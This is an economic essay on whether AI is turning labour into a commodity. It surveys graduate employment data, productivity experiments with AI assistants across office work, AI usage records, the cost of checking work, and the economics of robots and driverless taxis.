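Graduates in all subjects had an unemployment rate of 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in the summer of 2026, when the effect of better AI tools might have appeared. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

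Unemployment figures miss people who settle for work outside their field. Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, another Census Bureau paper, tracked graduates by field of study. For those from the fields most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, describes graduates ending up working in shops and restaurants. Junior programmers' pay can therefore stay the same while people trained for that job earn much less on average.

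In response, fewer students are studying computing. By spring 2026, enrolment in the subject at four-year American colleges had fallen by 8.4 percent, according to Hollingsworth and Forster. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) that undergraduate numbers were down more than 12 percent in the autumn. Most of the students who started that autumn will graduate around 2030. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, warns that firms will run short of mid-career staff within a few years if they keep avoiding beginners. Catalini and colleagues predict the same problem, which they call the "missing junior loop".

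### Does this look like a commodity market?

If machines had undercut junior workers, one would expect entry-level hiring to fall while pay held steady. Juniors, like the logo designers, would leave the trade rather than accept pay low enough to compete with a machine. Suppose an agent can do a junior's work for $12 an hour, including the cost of reviewing it, and shop jobs pay $17. A software firm will offer a junior no more than $12, and no graduate will accept that, so the job disappears. Payroll records then include only the juniors whose work is still worth more than the agent's, so their average salary looks steady.

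But an ordinary slump can look the same, because employers tend to stop hiring before they cut the pay they offer. Steady pay therefore does little to decide between the two explanations. Other measures would be more informative:

| Measure | Expected if entry-level work is becoming a commodity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to employers of a fixed, routine task | Falls as computing and review get cheaper | No payroll study follows one; prices for simple freelance work have probably fallen |
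| Earnings of people trained in exposed fields | Fall, including for those who find other work | Down 13 percent for graduates in the most exposed subjects |
| Entry-level hiring at firms that use AI | Falls first at these firms or their competitors | No difference at Danish workplaces up to the end of 2024 |
| Pay of experienced people for the same routine tasks | Falls too | Hard to observe, because their jobs also include other work |
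| Starting pay when fewer people graduate | Does not rise | Too early to tell |

The main evidence against a broad version of the commodity argument is that, so far, employers seem to want fewer beginners but still pay for experience. In a true commodity market, a beginner, a veteran and a machine would all get the same price. The data fit a market in which some routine tasks are becoming interchangeable but whole jobs are not.

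The case that labour is becoming a commodity would be much stronger if hiring and total starting pay, including bonuses, fell together for the same well-defined work. The fall would have to be larger where firms had adopted AI agents and persist among occupations with similar levels of education. It should also continue when interest rates fall and hiring recovers elsewhere.

The drop in enrolment will provide another test around 2030, when smaller classes graduate. A shortage of graduates would normally raise their starting pay, but not if Zhu's ceiling applies. Higher starting pay for routine programming would mean that firms still need people to do it, but if pay stays flat while the amount of software keeps growing, the cost of using machines is probably limiting it.

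## Experiments and usage records from other office work

AI has sped up many other office workers too, and in the first experiments beginners gained most, as junior programmers at Microsoft did with Copilot. Later studies are more mixed. Beginners catch up when the AI's answers are usually right, but experienced people often do better when the work requires spotting wrong answers. Spotting them matters more outside software, because few offices have anything like automated tests for code.

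### Early experiments with AI assistants

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer support workers while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Newer and less skilled staff gained most, and the most skilled gained little. This is probably because the assistant had learned from successful colleagues' conversations and passed their methods on.

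In Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 453 professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent, raised quality by 18 percent and narrowed the differences between workers. Noy told MIT News that the time savings would be smaller in real jobs, where people also have to check facts and write prompts.

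*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, that tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, such as planning a new product, consultants who used it completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster, and the quality of their work was 40 percent higher. The Decoder reported that the weaker consultants improved by 43 percent and the stronger ones by 17 percent. But on a business case designed so that the AI would fail, 84.5 percent of consultants without it reached the right answer, compared with 60 and 71 percent in the two groups that had it.

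As with programmers, narrower skill gaps make workers more interchangeable. Suppose a client values one consultant's report at $100 and a better consultant's at $150. If AI raises the value of the first by 43 percent and the second by 17 percent, the reports become worth $143 and about $176. The better report is then worth only 23 percent more than the other, down from 50 percent, so clients will pay a smaller premium for the better consultant. More people can also produce an acceptable report. As long as no machine can do the job alone, consultants' pay depends more on how many people want to do the work than on the cost of computing.

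### Whether beginners still catch up

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found the same narrowing in an experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem for pay, some with an AI assistant. The more educated participants led by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical less educated participant would outscore about 29 percent of the more educated group without AI and about 44 percent with it. In a later exercise without AI, the less educated participants kept part of their gain, but a sizeable gap reappeared.

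Studies of doctors mostly find that the least experienced gain most:

- In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised junior stroke specialists' share of correct treatment decisions from 67 to 83 percent, and non-specialists' from 60 to 85 percent. Expert specialists, who had less room to improve, showed no significant gain.
- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Differences by experience were no longer detectable once the doctors had seen the AI's suggestions, though so small a study could easily miss a moderate gap.
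- In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, mid-level doctors' accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent and senior doctors' from 59 to 83 percent. The gap between them hardly changed.

Performance gaps can also narrow because the best people get worse. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes an experiment in which law students who began with stronger analyses sometimes produced worse ones after incorporating the AI's revisions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI disrupted the routines of top performers. If AI makes workers more interchangeable by making the best ones worse, their employer gains little.

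In accounting, more experienced workers gained more from AI. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants using AI software finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and moved about 8.5 percent of their time from data entry to other work. The software gives each suggestion a confidence rating. Stanford GSB explains that when the rating is low, senior accountants tend to step in, while juniors are more likely to accept the suggestion anyway. The study was not a randomised trial, so some of the overall gains may be due to other differences between the firms that adopted the software and those that did not.

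AI can also produce more material than people can check. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studies financial analysts after FactSet, which supplies them with data, added AI to its service. The analysts' forecasts became less accurate on average, mainly among those with the most information to process. A statistical model given the same information showed no such decline, which suggests that the problem was the analysts' limited attention rather than the quality of the information.

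*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Gaps narrow when the AI supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its answers are reliable. They widen, or AI does harm, when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. In one trial, for example, Kenyan entrepreneurs had to choose which of the AI's open-ended business suggestions to follow.

Judging an AI's answers may also be a separate skill from knowing the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants studied a technical field with or without AI. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from using it. Gains depended on how well people drew out, filtered and verified the AI's answers, and those who did this badly gained little or even did worse. Giving participants a map of the main concepts made results more even, so employers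 may be able to standardise some of this skill too.

Most of these experiments tested assistants that suggest an answer, so they are weak evidence about experts who direct agents. Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that managers there increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical knowledge and the ability to carry out the work. The company is also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. These changes may be an early sign of what other employers will want, or they may be peculiar to a company that builds AI.

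### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

An AI assistant that helps beginners catch up with experts can lower the job's pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do. Automating the hard tasks therefore opens the job to more people and lowers its pay, while automating the easy ones does the reverse.

In 1980, stock and inventory clerks counted, weighed and shelved goods, checked them against specifications, compiled inventories and calculated prices. Computers took over much of the calculating and record-keeping, which had needed the most training. The remaining tasks were easier to learn, so employers could choose from many more applicants. By 2018 there were almost three times as many clerks as in 1980, and their real hourly pay had fallen by 13 percent.

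Accounting clerks had the opposite experience. Software took their basic bookkeeping but left them with the problems that needed specialised knowledge:

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |

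If hours per worker stayed the same, the total pay of inventory clerks was about 2.4 times as high in 2018 as in 1980, while that of accounting clerks was about 5 percent lower. So employers don't necessarily spend less on work when its hourly pay falls.

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They measure a task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, an ingenious but indirect method. They also find that occupations which lose many tasks tend to shrink, whatever happens to the expertise required. They acknowledge that firms may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which could also explain the decline in accounting clerks.

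Measures of AI exposure would not distinguish between these two jobs, because computers could do much of the routine work in both. Earlier software mostly took over tasks that programmers could reduce to fixed rules. Language models can also supply specialist knowledge, so more occupations may now come to need less expertise, as inventory clerks' work did. A support worker whose assistant already knows the answers needs less training, and the employer can recruit from a larger pool. The accounting software has so far had the opposite effect, since it removes data entry and leaves the doubtful cases to people who can recognise them. Both outcomes depend on people keeping the remaining tasks. If agents learn those too, the cost of an agent will limit what workers can earn from them.

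### What people hand over to AI

Records of AI use can show whether people delegate whole tasks or work through them with the AI. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if Claude does the task with little or no input from the user, even if the user then asks for changes. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 percent of business use through its programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, and about half of use on its chat website. In November 2025, users worked through the task with Claude in 52 percent of conversations on the website, and 45 percent were automated (Anthropic 2026).

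In June, Anthropic (2026) compared people who used Claude to write blog posts and articles in different products. A typical conversation took 13 rounds in the chat and Cowork products, while a typical session in Claude Code, which was built for programmers, had one human prompt. Claude also had more freedom in Claude Code when the products ran the same model. The share of work that people delegate therefore depends partly on habits and software design, and it could rise quickly even if the models don't improve.

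People stay more involved in the most valuable work. Anthropic matched conversations to the occupations in which people usually do such tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third, and users sent about one and a half times as many messages. That looks more like collaboration than replacement, though longer tasks may simply need more instructions.

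These records don't show what happens to the work after the conversation ends. As HR Dive noted in its account of an earlier Anthropic study, someone who asks for a complete memo may then rewrite it, so use recorded as automation can still involve a lot of human work. Programmers are also overrepresented in the data. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 percent of Claude use but 4 percent of American employment. Managers hold 7 percent of jobs, but management tasks make up only 4 percent of sessions.

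OpenAI's records show that users are delegating more work to AI, with lawyers well behind engineers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex, the company's agent. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. An AI model estimated those times, and the figures count requests whether or not Codex succeeded. Virtualization Review (2026) also points out that the volume of AI output does not measure completed work or its value.

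At companies that buy OpenAI's products, the average engineer got 27 percent of their AI output from Codex rather than ChatGPT, while the average legal worker got 2 percent. The share for legal and recruiting staff inside OpenAI was also close to zero in January 2026. It rose to about 20 percent by early April and then to 75 percent within a month, as the company ran training sessions and encouraged everyone to use Codex. The gap between engineers and legal workers at other companies may therefore be due as much to training and permission as to the difficulty of legal work. However, OpenAI's lawyers are unusual because they have free access to the tools and work alongside the people who build them.

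AI is also blurring the boundaries between occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) classified over 800,000 work messages that people in eight occupational groups sent to ChatGPT. Most concerned general tasks such as writing emails. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5 percent concerned a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the sender's. A salesperson might analyse customer data instead of asking an analyst. If the result is good enough, the analyst now competes with a colleague for that work. But the messages only show what people attempt, and specialists may still have to correct the results.

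Employers' accounts fit the payroll data, where hiring fell but dismissals did not rise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often found AI most valuable when they reorganised jobs around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so the sample leaves out firms that tried AI and gave it up.

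### Checking the work and answering for it

On the four conditions of a commodity, other office work differs from software mainly in how people check the result and who takes responsibility for it:

| Condition | Software | Other office work |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can specify the work | Written requests and tests cover much of it | Easy for forms and standard documents, harder for advice |
| Checking is cheap | Computers run tests in minutes, though people still review the code | A qualified person usually has to read it, and some mistakes surface years later |
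| Suppliers are interchangeable | Most programmers need no licence | Licences, confidentiality and personal trust often restrict the choice |
| Supply expands at near-constant cost | Limited by computing and reviewers' time | Limited by computing and the time of qualified reviewers, who take years to train |

Flaws in a contract can go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. LawSites (2025) reports a survey on legal AI in which 35 percent of respondents said easier verification would do most to increase their use of it, compared with 21 percent who chose greater accuracy. That ranking makes sense if a lawyer has to read the whole document anyway, because raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent then saves little time unless the AI also indicates where the remaining errors might be.

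Some tools do make checking faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30 percent with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. The paper's own randomised trial was on default judgments in debt cases. Courts can issue these judgments when the defendant doesn't respond. An AI assistant that highlights evidence and cites its sources made reviewers both faster and more accurate. The task is unusually well defined, but the result suggests that *v*, the cost of review, can also fall in work outside software.

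Agents can also produce work faster than people can read it. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, or all of it if the agents' output doubled. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. In response, staff have built monitoring tools, which take less effort than reading everything but will miss some mistakes.

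Responsibility is harder to automate than checking. A general counsel quoted by LawSites said that lawyers are answerable for checking their own work, whether or not they used AI. Clients can also forbid its use. In Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, a client allows AI if its benefit, *b*, is at least as large as the expected loss, *ρ* × *v*, where *v* is the value at stake and *ρ* reflects the perceived risk. Suppose AI saves $2,000 on a case and the client thinks it adds a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything at stake. The client will allow AI on cases worth up to $2 million. If better AI cuts the perceived risk to 0.01 percent, the limit rises to $20 million. So the rule protects lawyers' work on the largest cases, but it covers fewer cases as clients come to trust AI.

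There is little sign of commodity pricing among the largest American law firms. Zhang and colleagues report that these firms' revenue grew 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours were nearly flat, so they earned considerably more per hour. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. One explanation is that the most price-sensitive clients are moving to cheaper firms, leaving the expensive ones with clients who will pay more. But much of this movement began before generative AI, so the figures are poor evidence of AI's effect on prices.

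Companies also haven't moved much legal work in-house. In 2024, 29.0 percent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry, compared with 28.7 percent in 2019. AI agents may not yet be reliable enough to change this. In an October 2026 evaluation, the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks on a test of legal agents.

The clearest change is among people who represent themselves in court. They appeared in 16.8 percent of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this share rose 6.6 percentage points more than it did for prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The increase was especially large in several types of case that require a lot of drafting, which suggests that AI contributed.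 Some of these people would otherwise have dropped their claims, and household spending on lawyers has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. The price of drafting may already be close to the cost of computing for people who file alone, but they have to check the work themselves and bear the loss if it is wrong.

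## Physical work: robots, vehicles and their costs

AI agents can draft contracts but cannot do physical work on their own, so the argument that labour will become a commodity needs a further step to cover it. Supporters of the argument expect AI to help design and control robots, and factories to build them in huge numbers. The website Live in the Future compares humanoid robots with electric cars, solar panels and batteries. The site predicts that manufacturers will build the robots cheaply, improve them on their own factory floors and sell them widely once costs have fallen further.

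Among machines that do physical work, driverless taxis have advanced furthest. They have given millions of rides, though most of those rides still cost passengers at least as much as rides with a driver. Humanoid robots are known to do paid work at only a few sites.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers do well at things people find difficult, such as mathematics, and badly at things a small child can do, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. This became known as Moravec's paradox. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and can't grip it if it uses too little.

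Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the paradox to Restrepo's model, in which a finite amount of compute can do any task, including physical ones. Bara gives physical work a much higher compute cost per hour, *α*, than cognitive work. Let *L* be the hours that people spend on some essential physical task, and *Q*max the most compute the economy will ever have. People keep at least part of the task if

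*α* × *L* > *Q*max

because there will never be enough compute to take it all over. If compute grows without limit, people keep the task only if *α* is infinite, meaning that no amount of compute can do it.

Workers then also keep a share of national income. In Bara's formula, output is

*Y* = *A* × *C*^(1−*β*) × *P*^*β*

where *C* is cognitive work, *P* is physical work and *A* is the level of technology. Once machines do all the cognitive work and people all the physical work, workers receive the share *β*, however much compute there is. With *β* at one half, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises both output and physical workers' pay tenfold. The share stays constant only because this formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity below 1, physical workers would end up with nearly all income, and with one above 1 their share would shrink towards zero.

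In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work, and the available compute grows by 22 percent a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. These figures should not be read as a forecast. The example starts with 10²² operations a year, but Bara elsewhere gives that figure as the world's AI capacity per second. Correcting the unit cuts the 92 years to about six.

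The example also assumes a workforce of only about 500,000 people. If a billion people each did 2,000 hours of physical work a year, the corrected wait would be about 44 years, or about eight if better chips and algorithms together tripled effective compute every year. The model is useful for showing what must be true for people to keep physical work, but its dates depend almost entirely on the inputs.

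Those inputs are very uncertain. Bara cites estimates that dexterous work needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so at October's rent of $2.74 an hour, the computing would cost an employer roughly $3 to $2,700 an hour, on top of the cost of the robot.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of a robot hour is

(purchase price / working hours over the robot's life) + energy + maintenance + human supervision

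*Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) puts the cost of manufacturing an industrial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. If an employer pays $90,000, the middle of that range, and the robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, the purchase costs $15 an hour. Suppose also that electricity costs 10 cents an hour, yearly maintenance costs a tenth of the purchase price ($4.50 an hour), and one person paid $30 an hour watches five robots ($6 an hour). The total is then $25.60 an hour.

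Robots are also slow. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure that the Walker S2, made by the Chinese company UBTech, is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person on selected tasks. At half a person's speed, the robot in the example costs $51.20 for what a person does in an hour. A warehouse worker might earn $20. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Cost per robot hour | Cost of an hour's human work |
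|---|---|---|
| None | $25.60 | $51.20 |
| The robot costs $30,000 | $12.60 | $25.20 |
| It works 5,000 hours a year | $13.90 | $27.80 |
| One person watches 40 robots | $20.35 | $40.70 |
| It works as fast as a person | $25.60 | $25.60 |
| All four | $3.45 | $3.45 |

No single improvement would bring the cost below $20, but almost any two would. Robots could therefore stay uncompetitive through years of progress and then suddenly become much cheaper than people.

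Some of the improvements are harder than they look. Blake reports that humanoids run for two to four hours on a battery. A robot that works for three hours and then charges for two can work at most about 5,250 hours a year, even if it never breaks down. Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, says its Digit robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with $20 for an entry-level job at one factory that uses it. If Digit works at half a person's speed, it costs $20 to $50 to do what a person does in an hour.

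### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, while Tesla's best week reached 558,000. These numbers are more reliable than most in robotics because California's regulator collects its own data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

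Humans do very little of the driving on these rides. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff do not steer the cars. When a car's software sends a question, they reply with advice, which the software can reject. In February, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars and less than two minutes of staff time per ride, which would cost about 90 cents at $30 an hour.

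Senator Markey's office found that some of these staff work in the Philippines. A taxi driver has to be in the same city as the passenger, but Waymo can hire remote staff wherever pay is low, so the remaining workers are also easier to replace.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven driverless-vehicle companies would tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in. In California, they step in about four times per 100 Waymo rides, according to the regulator's data. The rate per mile did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nearly 48 percent of Waymo's miles in the state carried no passenger, up from 41 percent a quarter earlier. Those empty miles require no paid driver, but they still wear out the cars, which sometimes need help.

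Passengers have not yet seen much of the saving. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives average San Francisco fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. Tesla charged $8.17, probably with a subsidy. The gap between Waymo and the other two was closing, because Waymo's fares had fallen since June 2025 while Uber's and Lyft's had risen. But Waymo was still basing its fares on the price of a ride with a human driver rather than on the cost of computing.

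Waymo may not be able to charge much less. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, for Fortune, that Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and that the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. We can't work out the cost of a ride from that loss, because the division contains other businesses and much of the loss may be the cost of expansion. Waymo also pays depot workers, one of whom describes cleaning the cars in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026).

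S&P Global expects driverless rides to become more than 60 percent cheaper than human-driven ones, according to Quartz. But it forecasts that driverless rides will make up only about a tenth of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and will not match human-driven trips until around 2041.

### What has happened to drivers

So far, ride-hailing platforms may have lost more to robotaxis than their drivers have. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. In San Francisco, the median fare for a ride with a human driver stayed at $16.95, but the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. Across five cities with robotaxis, the platforms' percentage fee fell by 17.6 percent, while it rose by 6.9 percent nationwide. One explanation is that platforms facing a new competitor gave up some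 of their margin to keep drivers.

*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Quartz reports that drivers' hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco in late 2025. Base pay excludes bonuses, which nearly tripled per trip in the robotaxi cities over the two years Gridwise covered, so it makes the change in total pay look worse than it was. Gridwise cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

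Extra demand may also have protected drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that people who started using Waymo cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate as people who never tried it, so most of their Waymo rides were additional. But the sample had only 268 adopters, all unusually heavy users, and novelty may explain some of the extra rides.

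### Robots in factories and warehouses

About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat a set movement in a space designed around them. A humanoid is supposed to fit into a workplace designed for people and switch between jobs, which would make it a much closer substitute for a worker.

The best-documented paid work for humanoids is moving crates and loading parts. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates for the logistics company GXO under a multi-year contract. At a BMW factory, the Figure 02 robot ran for about 1,250 hours over ten months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or roughly one every 50 seconds. These are the companies' own figures, and Techstrong warns against treating such figures as audited. The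 companies have also disclosed little about how often a person had to intervene, and nobody can calculate the cost of supervision without that information. Fortune (2025) raised questions about how Figure described its BMW work.

A customer's repeat order is better evidence than the maker's statistics. After trying three Digit robots for a year at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, Toyota signed up for four more, according to Live in the Future's *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 13,000 Units Last Year*. Toyota evidently found them useful, but seven robots in a plant of that size are still an experiment.

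Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped 13,318 in 2025. HumanoidMegaHub reports that another firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. These buyers may use the robots to attract visitors, so the sales are weak evidence that the robots can replace workers.

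At the third quarter's pace, the total for 2026 would be about 54,000. That would be within Goldman Sachs' forecast of 50,000 to 100,000 but well below Bank of America's forecast of 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the BMW Numbers Actually Prove*. Manufacturers' targets have been less reliable. Sacra's *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics* reports that Tesla aimed to make 50,000 to 100,000 of its Optimus robots in 2026 at under $20,000 each. But in January its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Tesla's factories were not using Optimus "in a material way". Tesla has never published a production count, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*.

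### Unfamiliar homes

In a factory, engineers can set up the robot and its surroundings for one job. Homes are a harder test because each has different furniture and clutter. In September 2026 Figure published results from tests in 30 homes that were new to its robots, with tasks such as tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The robots completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version of the robots' model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent.

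The gap between the two versions is the more important result, because it suggests that robot makers can improve reliability a great deal by collecting more data, without inventing better hands. But Figure designed and ran the test itself, and a 56 percent success rate is too low for unsupervised housework. If the trials were independent, a robot given three such tasks would finish all of them about 18 percent of the time. Failures can also do more harm than in software, because a household can't undo a broken vase, let alone an injury to a child.

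Factory work with varied objects is difficult for robots too. Blake reports that robot hands still fail regularly when they have to adjust to what they are holding, and that they cannot reliably open different kinds of packaging.

### Years or decades

People who expect physical work to follow office work within a few years have some good evidence. Robot shipments have grown several-fold in a year, Figure's results improved sixfold with better data, and manufacturers can copy improved software to every compatible robot they have sold. Robots also don't have to match people at everything, since moving crates and driving are large occupations in themselves.

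One reason to expect slower change is the number of machines required. If humanoid shipments doubled every year from 54,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have built about 110 million by the end of 2036. Even if none wore out, that would be roughly one robot for every nine people in a physical workforce of a billion. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 1.2 million in 2030, which would require slightly faster growth at first, so assuming ten years of doubling is optimistic but not absurd. Manufacturers would also need enough motors, batteries and factories to sustain that growth.

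Safety rules can add cost as well as delay. China long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, though it has since relaxed the rule. With operators paid $30 an hour, such a rule costs $10 per vehicle-hour, compared with 70 cents at Waymo's staffing ratio. Regulators also approve driverless services place by place. Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a driver since 2020 but still serves only 15 cities.

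Driving is also more uniform than most manual work. Roads have markings and written rules, and a taxi makes similar journeys all day. A plumber works in a different building each time, often behind a wall that somebody altered without leaving a plan. On present evidence, the faster forecast is plausible for driving and repetitive warehouse handling, but the slower one is more convincing for repair work, construction and care.

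### Pay in manual trades

If machines make office work cheap while people still do the physical work, Bara's formula predicts that pay for physical work will rise. The American payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show little sign of this so far. Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs exposed to AI and the least exposed jobs, which include a lot of manual work. The comparison is only a rough guide to the trades, because that group also includes care and service jobs.

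It may be too early to see manual pay rise, since most office work has not become cheap yet. People leaving office careers could also hold manual pay down. In the example where pay for physical work rises tenfold, doubling the number of physical workers would reduce the gain to about sevenfold. Training and licences slow that movement into trades such as electrical work, so pay there might rise sooner than in warehouses. But the data centre building boom could also raise electricians' pay, even without a general scarcity of manual labour.
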